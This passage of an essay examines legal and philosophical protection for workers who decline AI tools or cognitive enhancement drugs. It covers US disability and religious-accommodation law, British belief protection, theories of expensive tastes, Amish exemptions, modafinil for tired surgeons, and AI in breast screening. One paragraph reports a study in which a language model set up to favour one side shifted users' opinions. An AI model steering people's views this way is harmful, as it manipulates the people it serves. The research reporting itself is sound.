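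People who decline AI may face the same difficulty, because a law that stops employers from penalising them for working without an AI assistant can't ensure that enough of their colleagues still know how to work that way.

### Why disability law doesn't cover most decliners

Under the ADA, an impairment counts as a disability if it substantially limits a major life activity compared with most people in the general population. Major life activities include thinking, concentrating and reading. This comparison seems to allow for what Buchanan describes. If most people took a drug that doubled their ability to concentrate, someone who hadn't taken it would be limited by comparison.

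But the limit has to come from an impairment, which the law defines as a disorder or condition of the body or mind. Ordinary concentration doesn't qualify. The EEOC's appendix excludes characteristics within the normal range, such as height or muscle tone, unless they result from a disorder. It also excludes lack of education, so even the literacy example doesn't meet the legal definition. A worker who can't read because of dyslexia may have a disability, but one who can't read because he left school at eight does not, although neither can complete the same job application.

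People without enhancements could come to count as disabled if doctors began to treat ordinary levels of ability as disorders. Before psychiatrists had a diagnosis for attention problems, people called some children inattentive. If a future diagnostic manual listed a "memory deficit" that included most unenhanced people, they might meet the legal definition of disability. To get legal protection this way, they would have to accept that something was wrong with them, a judgement many decliners reject.

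The EEOC's regulation also prevents people without disabilities from using the Act to challenge special treatment for people with disabilities. Suppose a firm excuses a blind accountant from using an AI tool that doesn't work with her screen reader. A sighted colleague who dislikes the tool can't claim that having to keep using it is discrimination.

Employers must accommodate limitations that result from a disability, but this duty does not extend to a disabled person's refusal of enhancement or AI for unrelated reasons. For example, an accountant who uses a wheelchair and objects to AI because of its energy use is in the same position as any other objector, and would have to rely on the law on conscience instead.

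People who decline enhancement or AI and have no impairment might have a claim in one unusual case, because the ADA also covers people whose employers wrongly regard them as impaired. If a manager dismissed a 62-year-old because he took her refusal to use AI as a sign of dementia, she could sue. She still couldn't demand an exemption from using AI, because people covered only on this basis have no right to accommodation.

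### When one person's refusal removes another's access

Some disabled people rely on AI every day. Blind people use it to describe photographs, and in 2023 Be My Eyes, an app that connects them with sighted volunteers, added an AI model that can describe images at any hour. A blind job seeker might use such a tool to find an unlabelled button on an application form or check her CV's layout. An employer who rejected every application written with AI, perhaps to be fair to people who don't use it, could exclude her.

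An EEOC example could lead to a more direct conflict. Allen, an IT specialist with a hearing disability, has frequent one-to-one meetings with the president of his small firm, which buys him speech-to-text software. Suppose the president declines AI and doesn't want software processing her voice. If she forbids the software, Allen can't follow the meeting. The firm could instead pay for a person to type captions or, if Allen signs, for a sign language interpreter. That would respect both of them, but it costs more. If there is no affordable alternative, Allen has the stronger claim, because he can't do his job without captions, while she would have to put up with something she objects to for the length of a meeting.

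Disabled people can also be the ones who object to AI. The EEOC says that an employer should give primary consideration to the accommodation an employee prefers but may choose a cheaper one if it is effective. As automatic captions improve, employers will have more reason to offer them in place of human captioners and interpreters. Deaf employees who prefer a person would then have to show that the software isn't effective for them, for example because it garbles technical terms or doesn't let them join the discussion.

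In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. It alleges that Intuit required her to take an automated video interview on HireVue's platform, refused her request for a human captioner, then turned her down and advised her to practise active listening. Both companies reject the allegations. The title of the American Foundation for the Blind's report on AI and disability, *Empowering or Excluding*, is apt because the same technology can help one disabled person get a job and prevent another from getting one.

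Rules that protect abstainers by restricting everyone else therefore need exceptions for disabled people, like those in New York City's pause on AI and Duke's rule on study drugs. But these exceptions can reveal who is disabled. The EEOC tells employers not to tell staff that a colleague is receiving an accommodation, even if coworkers ask why only she has a smartphone. In an office that banned AI except for disabled staff, anyone who opened an AI assistant would reveal a disability. A firm that lets all its employees choose whether to use AI avoids this, since nobody can tell who needs the assistant and who merely likes it.

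## Should refusal on grounds of conscience or preference be protected?

Disability law doesn't protect an accountant who objects to AI because of the energy it uses, but in the United States the law on religion may. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 employees to reasonably accommodate religious beliefs, and it defines religion broadly enough to cover some people who don't believe in a god. At least two Americans have relied on this to avoid using AI at work. Their employers agreed without a lawsuit, so no judge has yet decided how far the protection goes.

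### Erin Maus and David Durman

Erin Maus, a software engineer at a technology and entertainment company in North Carolina, is a Unitarian Universalist, a member of a liberal religion that emphasises the worth of every person. Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026) quotes a Business Insider report that in April 2026 she proposed an exemption from using AI on environmental and ethical grounds, after consulting an employment lawyer and her local minister. Her employer agreed in mid-May, and she now writes and reviews her code by hand.

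According to Futurism, the Unitarian Universalist Association had no firm position on AI at the time, so Maus was relying on her own reading of her faith. She also says that she finished her coding tasks as quickly as a colleague who used AI. This is only her impression, but if her employer shared it, exempting her would have seemed like little burden.

David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, edits grant applications and works on compliance. He has been a humanist for about 30 years, and Maus's success encouraged him to apply for an exemption. His main objection is that thinking through his work and dealings with others makes him a better person, so handing that thinking to a chatbot would weaken his ability to act morally. Weinberg (2026), in *Humanist Gets Religious Exemption from Using AI at Work*, also quotes him on harms including lost livelihoods, environmental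 damage and the theft of creative work.

With help from the American Humanist Association, Durman wrote to the university's Office of Equal Opportunity in late August. The office met him and his lawyer in mid-September to discuss how sincere his views were, and approved the request on 25 September 2026.

Durman's exemption is narrow. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he does not have to use AI himself to complete his work, but may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through sites that run on it. He did not ask for more, and he told Osmonbekov that he wasn't trying to affect other people's work. His objection covers generative AI, not older tools such as autocorrect.

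Palmer (2026), in *U of Kentucky Says Humanist Admin Exempt From AI*, describes Durman as objecting to a requirement to use AI. But Durman says the university had only encouraged staff to use it, and that he applied for an exemption early in case it became compulsory. This makes the case a weaker precedent than the headlines suggest. Title VII deals with conflicts between a belief and a work requirement, so the university may have accommodated Durman before it had to. Excusing him was also easy, since nobody was required to use AI. The university's spokesperson said it may review accommodations as technology and job duties change.

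Successful requests are also easier to hear about than failed ones. An employee whose employer refuses her request may comply or leave quietly, and the public would probably learn of it only if she sued. HR Dive (2026) describes a request that was still pending, from a man who makes digital films and videos and says his religion forbids him to work on projects with AI-generated images. His employer was trying to find out whether it could keep his work off AI platforms, and whether he had already used software that enhances pictures automatically.

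### The test under Title VII

National Law Review's *The Mark of the Bot* (2026) divides the legal analysis into three steps. The employee must have a sincere religious belief, the belief must conflict with a work rule or duty, and the employer must be able to resolve the conflict without undue hardship.

An EEOC regulation, *“Religious” nature of a practice or belief* (1980), counts moral or ethical beliefs as religious if someone sincerely holds them with the strength of traditional religious views, so a humanist can qualify. The standard comes from *United States v. Seeger* (1965), a Supreme Court case about conscientious objectors to military service. The belief doesn't have to match official doctrine, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) quotes a former EEOC chair who says that even a belief held by only one person can count.

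Social, political and economic views do not qualify for religious accommodation, and neither do personal preferences. An employee who says only that AI takes jobs or harms the environment may be expressing a secular opinion. But many objections mix religious and secular reasons, and Sargeant and VanFleteren (2026) explain in *For Some Workers, AI Resistance Is a Matter of Faith* that a political view can qualify if it belongs to a comprehensive religious belief system. Two engineers might object to data centres' energy use in almost identical words, but only the one whose objection is part of her religion could ask for an accommodation.

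Employers can question an employee's sincerity, but their lawyers advise great caution. A West Virginia coal miner refused to use a hand scanner to record his hours because he associated it with the "mark of the beast", the sign of the Antichrist's followers in the Book of Revelation. His employer wouldn't let him use a keypad instead, though it had let workers with injured hands do so. In 2015 a federal jury awarded him more than half a million dollars, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

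An employee who misunderstands how a tool works may have no real conflict between her beliefs and her duties. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), lawyers at a firm that advises employers, recommend in *Flashpoints In Focus* asking whether the employee objects to using Microsoft's Copilot herself or to handling anything made with AI's help. The first objection is much easier to accommodate. A worker who refused to touch any product made with AI's help could hardly do any work on an assembly line that uses AI throughout.

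For decades, many US courts let employers refuse a religious accommodation as an "undue hardship" if it cost more than a trifling amount. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), ruling that an employer must show that an accommodation would bring substantial increased costs in relation to its particular business. Gerald Groff, an Evangelical Christian who delivered mail for the US Postal Service, would not work on Sundays. The Postal Service gave his Sunday Amazon deliveries to other carriers and disciplined him until he resigned in 2019. The Supreme Court sent his case back to the lower courts to apply the new test.

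The ruling also settles several points that matter for AI. Resentment among colleagues counts as hardship only if it affects the running of the business, and hostility to religion never counts. An employer that rejects one accommodation has to consider others. A large firm may have to accept a cost that a small one could refuse.

### When the target assumes AI

*Groff* leaves a hard question about jobs that don't require AI but set targets that assume its use. Suppose a firm demands 40 accounts a month, more than anyone can complete without AI, and a humanist accountant who refuses the AI assistant completes only 25. The target in effect requires her to use AI, so it seems to conflict with her belief, but no court has considered the point.

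Excusing her is a greater burden on a small firm than on a large one. If each account brings in $300 and nobody else can take on the 15 she doesn't finish, the firm loses $54,000 a year. That is nearly 2% of income from accounts at a firm with 20 accountants, but about 0.02% at a firm with 2,000. A court might well call the loss substantial for the smaller firm but probably not for the larger one, unless so many accountants asked for the same exemption that the losses added up.

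The firm should look for cheaper solutions before refusing. Colleagues might take some of the accounts, or she might move to audits of unusual cases, where the assistant helps less. The firm could also pay her for 25 accounts instead of 40, which would remove much of the cost. But according to the EEOC's *Section 12* (2021), a pay cut isn't a reasonable accommodation if an alternative would avoid one. That guidance is not legally binding and predates *Groff*.

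When the gap in output is very large, the employer will probably win. HR Dive quotes a lawyer who imagines a customer service worker completing three requests a day without AI while a colleague completes 40 with it. Solowey and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to let a paralegal summarise company filings without AI if that takes four times as long. These are the opinions of lawyers who mostly advise employers, and judges may disagree. Still, the better AI gets at a job, the weaker a religious worker's claim to do the job without it. Solowey and colleagues advise employers to put in writing that they may revisit an exemption, because one that is reasonable today might be an undue hardship in six months.

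Sargeant and VanFleteren recommend that employers who consider AI essential say so in job descriptions and record its effect on productivity. They also warn that if people did the job successfully before AI, an employee can argue that the tool is only a convenience. A job description would be useful evidence for the employer, but it shouldn't settle the matter, since an employer could otherwise defeat any claim by rewriting it.

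The law on religion may make things worse for people who simply prefer to work without AI. If a firm lets one accountant ignore its AI assistant because she doesn't like it, a religious colleague can point to her as proof that an exemption causes little hardship. A manager who would have overlooked her refusal therefore has a legal reason to be strict, and Solowey and colleagues tell employers to make sure that nobody is quietly opting out for nonreligious reasons without consequences.

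### Philosophical belief in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects "any religious or philosophical belief", so a worker there doesn't have to present an ethical objection as a religion. The leading case concerned Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, who said that he lost his job because of his belief in man-made climate change and the duty to act on it. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), decided under earlier rules, an appeal tribunal held that a philosophical belief qualifies if:

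1. the person genuinely holds it;
2. it is a belief and not just an opinion based on the information currently available;
3. it concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life;
4. it has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance;
5. it is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

An accountant who refuses AI because it gets tax rules wrong would fail the second condition, since a more accurate model should change her mind. Durman's belief that people must do their own moral thinking would have a good chance of meeting all five. The official notes to the Act give humanism as an example of a protected belief, and say that support for a football team would not be protected.

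Two cases about food suggest how a tribunal might treat a general objection to AI, though neither decision binds other tribunals. In *Conisbee v Crossley Farms* (2019), a waiter claimed protection as a vegetarian and lost, partly because people become vegetarians for many reasons, such as health, taste and animal welfare. A few months later, in *Casamitjana v League Against Cruel Sports* (2020), another tribunal accepted ethical veganism, which shapes nearly everything a committed vegan buys, eats and wears. People also avoid AI for many reasons, so "I don't use AI" resembles vegetarianism, and a worker would do better to describe the deeper conviction behind it.

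A protected belief does not guarantee a British worker an exemption. Employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, but they have no such duty to accommodate beliefs. A worker who objects to a general rule usually has to claim indirect discrimination and show that the rule puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer can then defend the rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, which could include speed or quality.

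Having to show that a group shares the disadvantage makes protection harder to get for people with unusual convictions. Anna Gray, who worked for the fashion company Mulberry and wrote fiction in her spare time, lost her job after refusing to sign a contract that gave the company copyright in her work. She argued that she held a philosophical belief in people's right to own what they create. An appeal tribunal decided against her partly because she couldn't show that anyone else shared the belief and suffered the same disadvantage. In *Gray v Mulberry* (2019), the Court of Appeal also dismissed her case, finding that she had refused in order to protect her own work and not because of the belief. An illustrator who won't let an employer feed her drawings to an AI model might face both problems.

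British law protects more kinds of belief than American law but requires less of employers once a belief qualifies. Neither system protects someone who just prefers to work without AI.

### Why treat belief differently from preference?

Erler would instead distinguish people who can't safely take an enhancement from people who could but refuse, whether from conviction or taste. If everyone at work took a stimulant that was safe for most people, except a man with a heart condition and a woman who thought it wrong to alter her mind, Erler would protect only the man. Applied to AI, this rule would give Maus and Durman no claim and protect almost nobody except some disabled people.

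The obvious argument for Erler's line is that the woman has a choice and the man doesn't, but she has a choice only in the sense that she is physically able to take the pill. Pacifists are physically able to fight, and some countries still excuse them from combat because they think it is wrong to make people do what they believe to be seriously immoral. Anyone who agrees has a reason to protect some people who could enhance safely, unless the stakes at work are too small for the comparison to hold.

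Protecting her also burdens others. If the firm excuses her from the stimulant and still expects the same total output, her colleagues do more, or the owners earn less. They may reasonably ask why they should make sacrifices for a conviction they don't share.

### Expensive tastes

Political philosophers have discussed this question as the problem of "expensive tastes". In the first part of "What Is Equality?" (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Louis who deliberately acquires an expensive taste. A society that tried to make everyone equally satisfied would have to give Louis extra money, which seems unfair to people with cheaper tastes. Dworkin concluded that justice requires equal resources, and that people should pay for their tastes out of their own share.

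Ronald Dworkin illustrated the idea with shipwrecked people who use equal numbers of clamshells to bid for everything on a desert island. The more other people want something, the higher its price, so what people pay reflects what others give up for their way of life. On this view, the accountant who finishes 25 accounts instead of 40 should bear the cost of the difference, whether she refuses AI because of her faith or because she enjoys doing sums.

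Dworkin's view gives no reason to charge decliners more than their choice actually costs, so it is less harsh on them than it first seems. The accountant might fairly earn less if she does less. But if she completes as many accounts as her colleagues, the firm has no cost to pass on, and refusing her a promotion because she rarely logs in to the assistant would penalize her for something that costs the firm nothing. An employer that followed Dworkin's principle would have to assess work by its results and ignore how many prompts employees enter.

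G. A. Cohen, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice" (1989) that what matters is whether people can help having an expensive taste. He imagined Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap and photography isn't, so Paul can't afford a hobby he enjoys. Cohen thought that if Paul couldn't have helped hating fishing, his situation is bad luck and he has a claim to help. Louis has no such claim, because he set out to acquire his taste.

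Decliners resemble Paul more than Louis. An accountant who liked to draft her own letters in 2021 had a taste that cost nobody anything extra, since everyone else drafted their own letters too. Other people's choices then made the taste she already had expensive. Cohen argued in "Expensive Taste Rides Again" (2004) that someone may be perfectly content with a taste and still reasonably regret that it costs so much.

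But Cohen's test doesn't separate belief from preference. Durman can't drop his humanism at will, and Paul can't make himself enjoy fishing. Some preferences are as hard to change as a faith, and some people change their faith fairly easily. If the argument supports protecting people who can't help objecting to AI, it also supports protecting some people who dislike AI but have no principled objection to it.

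Dworkin and Cohen asked how a whole society should distribute its resources, not what a particular employer owes a particular employee. Even if Cohen is right that the accountant deserves help, the duty to provide it might fall on taxpayers rather than her employer. If it fell on employers, a small firm with one objector would pay for a misfortune it did little to cause.

### Integrity and freedom of thought

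A better argument for giving belief priority starts from integrity, the ability to live by one's own deepest commitments. In *Secularism and Freedom of Conscience* (2011), Jocelyn Maclure and Charles Taylor distinguish convictions that give people moral direction, whether religious or secular, from ordinary preferences. Someone forced to betray such a conviction loses part of what makes life meaningful, while someone forced to give up a preference is only disappointed. Cécile Laborde also defends some exemptions on the basis of integrity in *Liberalism's Religion* (2017).

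This explains why a pacifist's objection to fighting counts for more than a football fan's wish not to miss the season. It also suggests that American law is wrong to protect a religious environmentalist but not a secular one with equally strong convictions. The Supreme Court came close to correcting this for military service in *Welsh v. United States* (1970). It let Elliott Welsh qualify as a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War even though he had crossed out the reference to his religious training on the form.

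Using a chatbot may never threaten someone's integrity as much as killing does. Durman has a strong case because he thinks doing his own reasoning is part of being moral, and his job consists largely of reasoning. Someone who objects to AI only for its environmental effects but drives to work might find it harder to show that her convictions are consistent. But most people's convictions are inconsistent somewhere, which is one reason courts don't require consistency.

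Some preferences are closely tied to integrity, and there is no clear line between pride in a craft and a conviction about how to live. Thuy Pisone still makes her own slides because she worked hard to become good at it. A translator may feel that correcting machine output all day has ended the career she chose, even though she has no moral objection to the machine.

The political theorist Brian Barry was sceptical of exemptions. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he argued that usually either a rule is important enough to apply to everyone or the case against it is strong enough to drop it. By the same reasoning, a firm that can excuse anyone who claims a religious objection should ask whether it needs to make anybody use the assistant. Letting anyone decline would spare staff from explaining their faith to a human resources department, and it would help people who don't know their rights.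 Both known exemptions went to people with professional help, and Durman's lawyer told Osmonbekov that many humanists don't realise they can ask.

Barry's argument doesn't help when a firm can afford a few exemptions but not many. Somebody then has to decide who gets them, and integrity is a better basis than order of application. The employer still has to find out whose conviction is sincere. Conscientious objectors to the Vietnam War usually had to do two years of civilian work instead, which discouraged people who only wanted to avoid inconvenience. A firm could similarly offer objectors a lower target with somewhat lower pay. But this favours people who can afford the loss, and they aren't necessarily more sincere.

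Another argument, based on freedom of thought, could cover people with no particular creed. International human rights law allows governments to limit how people act on their beliefs but not what they think. A UN special rapporteur, Ahmed Shaheed, suggested in 2021 that freedom of thought includes the right not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished for them and not to have them impermissibly altered. AI could affect the first and third of these rights. An assistant that records every draft lets an employer see half-formed ideas that used to stay in the writer's head.

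There is some evidence that an assistant can also change what people think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers set up to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved towards it. Commercial assistants don't usually have such deliberate instructions, and the study measured opinions only once, straight after the writing. The study is still a reason to take seriously people who say they want to work out their views unaided.

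Freedom of thought is a weak basis for a legal claim against an employer. Employers have always told staff what to write and how to reach decisions, and a press officer has no right to refuse a statement just because she disagrees with it. An employee can also read an AI assistant's suggestion and reject it. The argument is stronger where people have to form their own views, such as in a student's essay or a juror's verdict. There it protects anyone who would rather think unaided, whether or not the reason is religious. It does not cover refusing an AI tool that only books meeting rooms.

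### The Amish

The exemptions described so far cover individuals, but the Amish, a North American Christian group whose communities limit their use of modern technology, have won exemptions as a community.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court excused three Amish fathers whom Wisconsin had fined $5 each for keeping their children out of school after eighth grade. The Amish had shown a history of nearly 300 years, a close link between their faith and their daily life, and practical training at home that prepared teenagers for work in the community. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that few other groups could show the same.

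Burger also sharply distinguished belief from preference. He wrote that if the Amish had rejected modern values as the writer Henry David Thoreau did when he went to live alone at Walden Pond, their choice would be philosophical and personal, and the Constitution's protection of religion would not cover it. Durman came to humanism as a teenager by reading David Hume and the Stoics, so Burger might have classed him with Thoreau. The rules for employers are more generous than Burger's.

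Social Security, the US public pension system, led to a longer dispute. The Amish believe that the church should care for its old and sick members, and many regard public insurance as a failure of faith and duty. When Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, refused to pay the tax, federal agents seized three of his horses in 1961 and sold them. In 1965 Congress created an exemption for self-employed members of religious groups. It has strict conditions:

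- The applicant must belong to a recognised religious group and follow its established teachings against accepting insurance benefits, public or private.
- The applicant must give up all Social Security and Medicare benefits.
- The group must have existed continuously since the end of 1950.
- The group must have made reasonable provision for its dependent members for a substantial period.

These conditions deal with two common objections to exemptions. Other taxpayers lose little, because people who don't pay in don't take anything out. And hardly anyone would join the Amish to avoid the tax, so officials don't have to question each applicant closely about their sincerity. But the rule excludes people with equally strong convictions who belong to a new group or to none, so neither Maus nor Durman would qualify.

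The exemption didn't originally cover employment. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, employed other Amish people and refused to pay Social Security tax for them. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that the tax conflicted with his faith but ruled against him unanimously, because the system couldn't work if people could opt out whenever it conflicted with their beliefs. Chief Justice Burger, who had written the opinion in *Yoder*, added that people who go into business by choice can't impose their religious limits on laws that bind everyone else in that business. Congress extended the exemption to employment in 1988, but only where employer and employee both belong to exempt groups, so an Amish carpenter who works for a non-Amish builder still pays the tax.

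Amish people can live without many technologies partly because their neighbours, schools and employers do too. The Deaf community risks losing this kind of support as fewer people sign. People who decline AI could also support one another. For example, software engineers who object to AI could found a company that works without it, and they would not need anyone's permission. But they would have to find customers willing to pay its prices, and they would be exempt from AI only as long as the company lasted.

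Communal exemptions can also be hard on members who disagree. In *Yoder*, Justice William Douglas objected in a partial dissent that the court had heard from only one of the children about what she wanted. An adult who leaves the Amish starts paying Social Security tax but gets no pension credit for the years they were exempt.

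## May a job ever require enhancement or AI?

A patient could die because a surgeon refused a drug that would have kept her alert. That is a much better reason to take the choice away from a worker than the money a firm may lose when an accountant refuses AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons who operate after a sleepless night seriously injure 4 patients in every 100, and that a safe drug would cut this to 3. A hospital that does 1,000 such operations a year could prevent ten serious injuries by requiring the drug. The same argument applies to pilots and air traffic controllers, whose mistakes can kill far more people at once. Erler opposes most direct coercion, but he thinks it might be tolerable in jobs like these, because preventing deaths matters more than a company's profits.

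### What modafinil does for tired doctors

Sugden and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of pharmacological enhancement on the cognitive and clinical psychomotor performance*, kept 39 healthy male doctors awake for a night, then gave 20 of them 200 milligrams of modafinil and the other 19 a placebo. Between 6 and about 8 in the morning, the doctors took a set of psychological tests and used a virtual-reality simulator for keyhole surgery. Those on modafinil solved memory and planning problems more efficiently, made less impulsive decisions and redirected their attention more easily than those on the placebo, but they did no better on the simulator.

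If the published test statistics come from simple comparisons of the two groups, the groups differed by roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations on the psychological tests. That is several times the 0.12 that Roberts and colleagues found for modafinil in rested adults, so the drug seems to help tired people much more. But the study had only 39 doctors, so the true differences could be much smaller.

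The trial did not measure whether the drug protects patients. The doctors treated no patients during it and took only a single dose, and the trial did not compare the drug with alternatives such as a nap or coffee. Imperial College London's *Preliminary study examines effects of 'cognitive enhancement' drug on sleep-deprived doctors* (2011) quotes Sugden's warning that nobody knows how scores on such tests relate to someone's performance as a doctor. Fox News ran the story under a headline about doctors on smart drugs performing better surgery, although the simulator tests had not shown this.

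Caffeine may provide some of the same benefit as modafinil. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Surgeons Dexterity* describes an experiment in which 18 medical students used the same type of simulator. When sleep-deprived and on a placebo, they took a median of 41 seconds to complete a task and made 66 errors, compared with 35 seconds and 59 errors when rested. After 150 milligrams of caffeine, their scores did not differ detectably from their rested scores, except for errors on one measure. An experiment this small could easily miss a difference, but the result is a reason to test modafinil against caffeine before requiring anyone to take modafinil.

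*Sleep deprivation*, a review of research on sleep loss, reports that repeated doses of modafinil may not stop performance from declining over a long period without sleep, and could make people overconfident in their abilities. A tired, overconfident surgeon might start an operation she should have handed to a colleague.

### How a drug could become a duty

Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent argue in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties* (2014) that professionals could one day have a duty to take an enhancement drug if a better one is developed. Surgeons once had no duty to clean their hands with carbolic acid, because nobody had established that it worked and few could get it. Once antiseptics were proven, cheap and safe, surgeons could no longer refuse to use them. Professions also override their members' preferences in other ways, such as requiring them to give up evenings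 for training.

Carbolic acid stays on the skin, while modafinil acts on the brain, so Santoni de Sio and colleagues add a closer comparison. Society expects drivers with epilepsy or diabetes to take medication because they could endanger other road users, not for the sake of their own health. If protecting others can justify expecting people to take a drug that affects the brain, it shouldn't matter whether the drug treats an illness or enhances a healthy person. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also cite 2009 guidance for surgeons from the health department of Queensland, Australia, which suggested up to 400 milligrams of caffeine, or five to six cups of coffee, against fatigue. The department chose caffeine over modafinil because caffeine was cheaper and easier to get. If those were the only reasons, modafinil could replace coffee once it became as cheap and easy to get.

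They claim only that such a duty could arise in emergencies, when the surgeon can't take a nap and no rested surgeon can replace her. This makes the claim much easier to accept, but modafinil is badly suited to emergencies. According to *Fatigue in Aviation*, it reaches its peak in the blood two to four hours after a dose, and half of it is still there 12 to 15 hours later. A surgeon who took a pill when the ambulance arrived might finish operating before it had its full effect, then struggle to sleep. To be ready, she would have to take it in advance, on nights when there might be no emergency.

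The comparison with drivers also gives less support for requiring enhancement than it seems to. People with epilepsy can refuse medication, but they must not drive unless their seizures are under control. Someone who doesn't want the medication can take the bus. By the same reasoning, a tired surgeon must not operate unsafely, but she may hand over the operation instead of taking a pill.

### Who has to deal with the tiredness?

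The argument from harm could support three duties. A duty to take modafinil would take away the surgeon's choice about what goes into her body. A duty not to operate when unfit would leave her that choice, but she would have to admit that she was too tired and hand over the operation. A hospital's duty to prevent fatigue would fall on the people who write the rota.

Few people dispute that surgeons shouldn't operate when unfit. But a surgeon can meet this duty only if someone can take over and her hospital won't penalize her for asking. If it docks her pay for going home, she has a reason to keep operating, whether or not she takes an enhancement drug.

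A hospital can usually do more about fatigue than a surgeon can. Flindall's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Acute mental fatigue and cognitive performance in the medical profession*, reports that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had introduced few measures to prevent mistakes caused by fatigue. Some employers had asked staff to opt out of the European limit on working hours because the NHS couldn't function within it. Flindall also compared drugs with computerised checklists that prompt tired doctors to pass on the right information when they hand over patients. If managers at an understaffed hospital required modafinil, they would be making employees take a drug to solve a staffing problem.

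Milder measures also reduce the drug's benefit. Suppose a protected nap on the night shift cut injuries from 4 in 100 operations to 3.2. In 1,000 operations a year, the drug would then spare 2 more patients from injury instead of 10. Naps and extra surgeons cost money that could treat other patients, and a remote hospital may be unable to hire a second surgeon at any price. The case for the drug is strongest there, but a hospital that relies on it every week is no longer dealing with an emergency.

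Goold and Maslen (2014) conclude in *Must the surgeon take the pill?* that the law is highly unlikely to oblige surgeons to take enhancement drugs. In *Obliging surgeons to enhance* (2014), they add that an injured patient would find it nearly impossible to prove that the drug would have prevented the injury. This would be hard even with a drug that plainly worked. Suppose a drug would spare ten people a year, one in four of the patients whom tired surgeons injure. English civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, and each injured patient could show only a one-in-four chance that the drug would have helped, so all of them would lose. A hospital would not need a lost lawsuit to justify requiring the drug, so the difficulty of suing surgeons doesn't settle what their employers may require.

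### Vaccines and "go pills"

Bodily integrity, the right to resist unwanted interference with one's body, is the main reason not to let employers require drugs. Hospitals already override this right to some extent by requiring staff to get vaccinated. Erler reports that many American hospitals require a flu vaccine. Some exempt staff who object on medical, religious or philosophical grounds, while others have fired people who refused without a medical reason.

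In disputes over workplace vaccine rules, courts and arbitrators have mostly looked at how much the vaccine protects others and what else the worker could do. In June 2021 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit against Houston Methodist Hospital by 117 employees who objected to its COVID-19 vaccine rule. He said the rule was not coercive because they could work elsewhere, and 153 people then resigned or lost their jobs. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court let the government require the vaccine for staff at hospitals that take federal health funding, with medical and religious exemptions. The same day, it blocked a rule that would have made large employers in general require vaccination or weekly tests. Both Supreme Court decisions depended on what Congress had authorised, but they left stricter rules for people who look after the sick.

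Even a mild requirement can fail if the evidence for it is weak. In 2015 and 2018, labour arbitrators in Ontario struck down hospital rules that made nurses choose between getting a flu vaccine and wearing a mask all season. They found too little evidence that the masks protected patients. By that standard, a trial of 39 doctors that involved no patients could not justify a hospital rule requiring modafinil.

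A vaccine is also a smaller demand than a stimulant. A nurse has a flu vaccine once a year, and it doesn't affect how she thinks or sleeps, while a surgeon might need modafinil on every long shift. The surgeon is often tired because of the rota, but no rota can stop a nurse from catching flu.

The US military has gone further than hospitals. For years the Air Force gave pilots on long missions the amphetamine Dexedrine, known as "go pills". Its consent form described the drug as voluntary, but warned that a commander could judge a pilot who declined it unfit to fly the mission. The commander also set the length of the mission, so in practice a pilot who wanted to fly had to take the pill, even though the rule seemed only to bar unfit pilots from flying and let them choose how to stay fit.

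Erler gives two reasons why such pressure might be more acceptable for pilots than for other workers. The drug also protects the pilot, by making a crash from fatigue less likely, and national defence may matter more than the benefits of enhancement elsewhere. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because patients may refuse many drugs that would benefit them. The second depends on the mission and applies poorly to a training flight.

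Amphetamines also carry risks. In April 2002 an American pilot who had taken Dexedrine mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers near Kandahar, Afghanistan, killing four. His lawyers argued that the Air Force had pressed him to take a drug that might have impaired his judgement, which the Air Force denied. Erler reports that the military has been turning to modafinil as a safer alternative. *Fatigue in Aviation* finds that modafinil helps sleep-deprived pilots fly better, but most of the studies it reviews involved people who had been awake for more than 40 hours, so they provide little evidence about an airline pilot at the end of an ordinary night flight.

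### When the tool is outside the body

A radiologist who refuses to let software help her read mammograms can hardly appeal to bodily integrity, because nothing enters her body. If the software finds cancers that she would miss, there is much less to weigh against the argument that her refusal harms patients.

The Swedish MASAI trial is good evidence that AI can help with breast cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This shows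 that AI was not appreciably worse, but not that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

In a programme that screens 100,000 women, these figures amount to about 140 more cancers found. But the trial compared two ways of organising screening, not radiologists who accept AI with those who refuse it. A programme could use AI on every scan and still employ a few people who read without it, for example as second readers on the most worrying scans. They might catch some of the software's mistakes, since they wouldn't have seen its suggestions.

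### Could declining AI be negligent?

Under the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts her practice. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor who declines to use AI has a good defence as long as many responsible doctors work without it, but that defence will weaken as more of them adopt AI.

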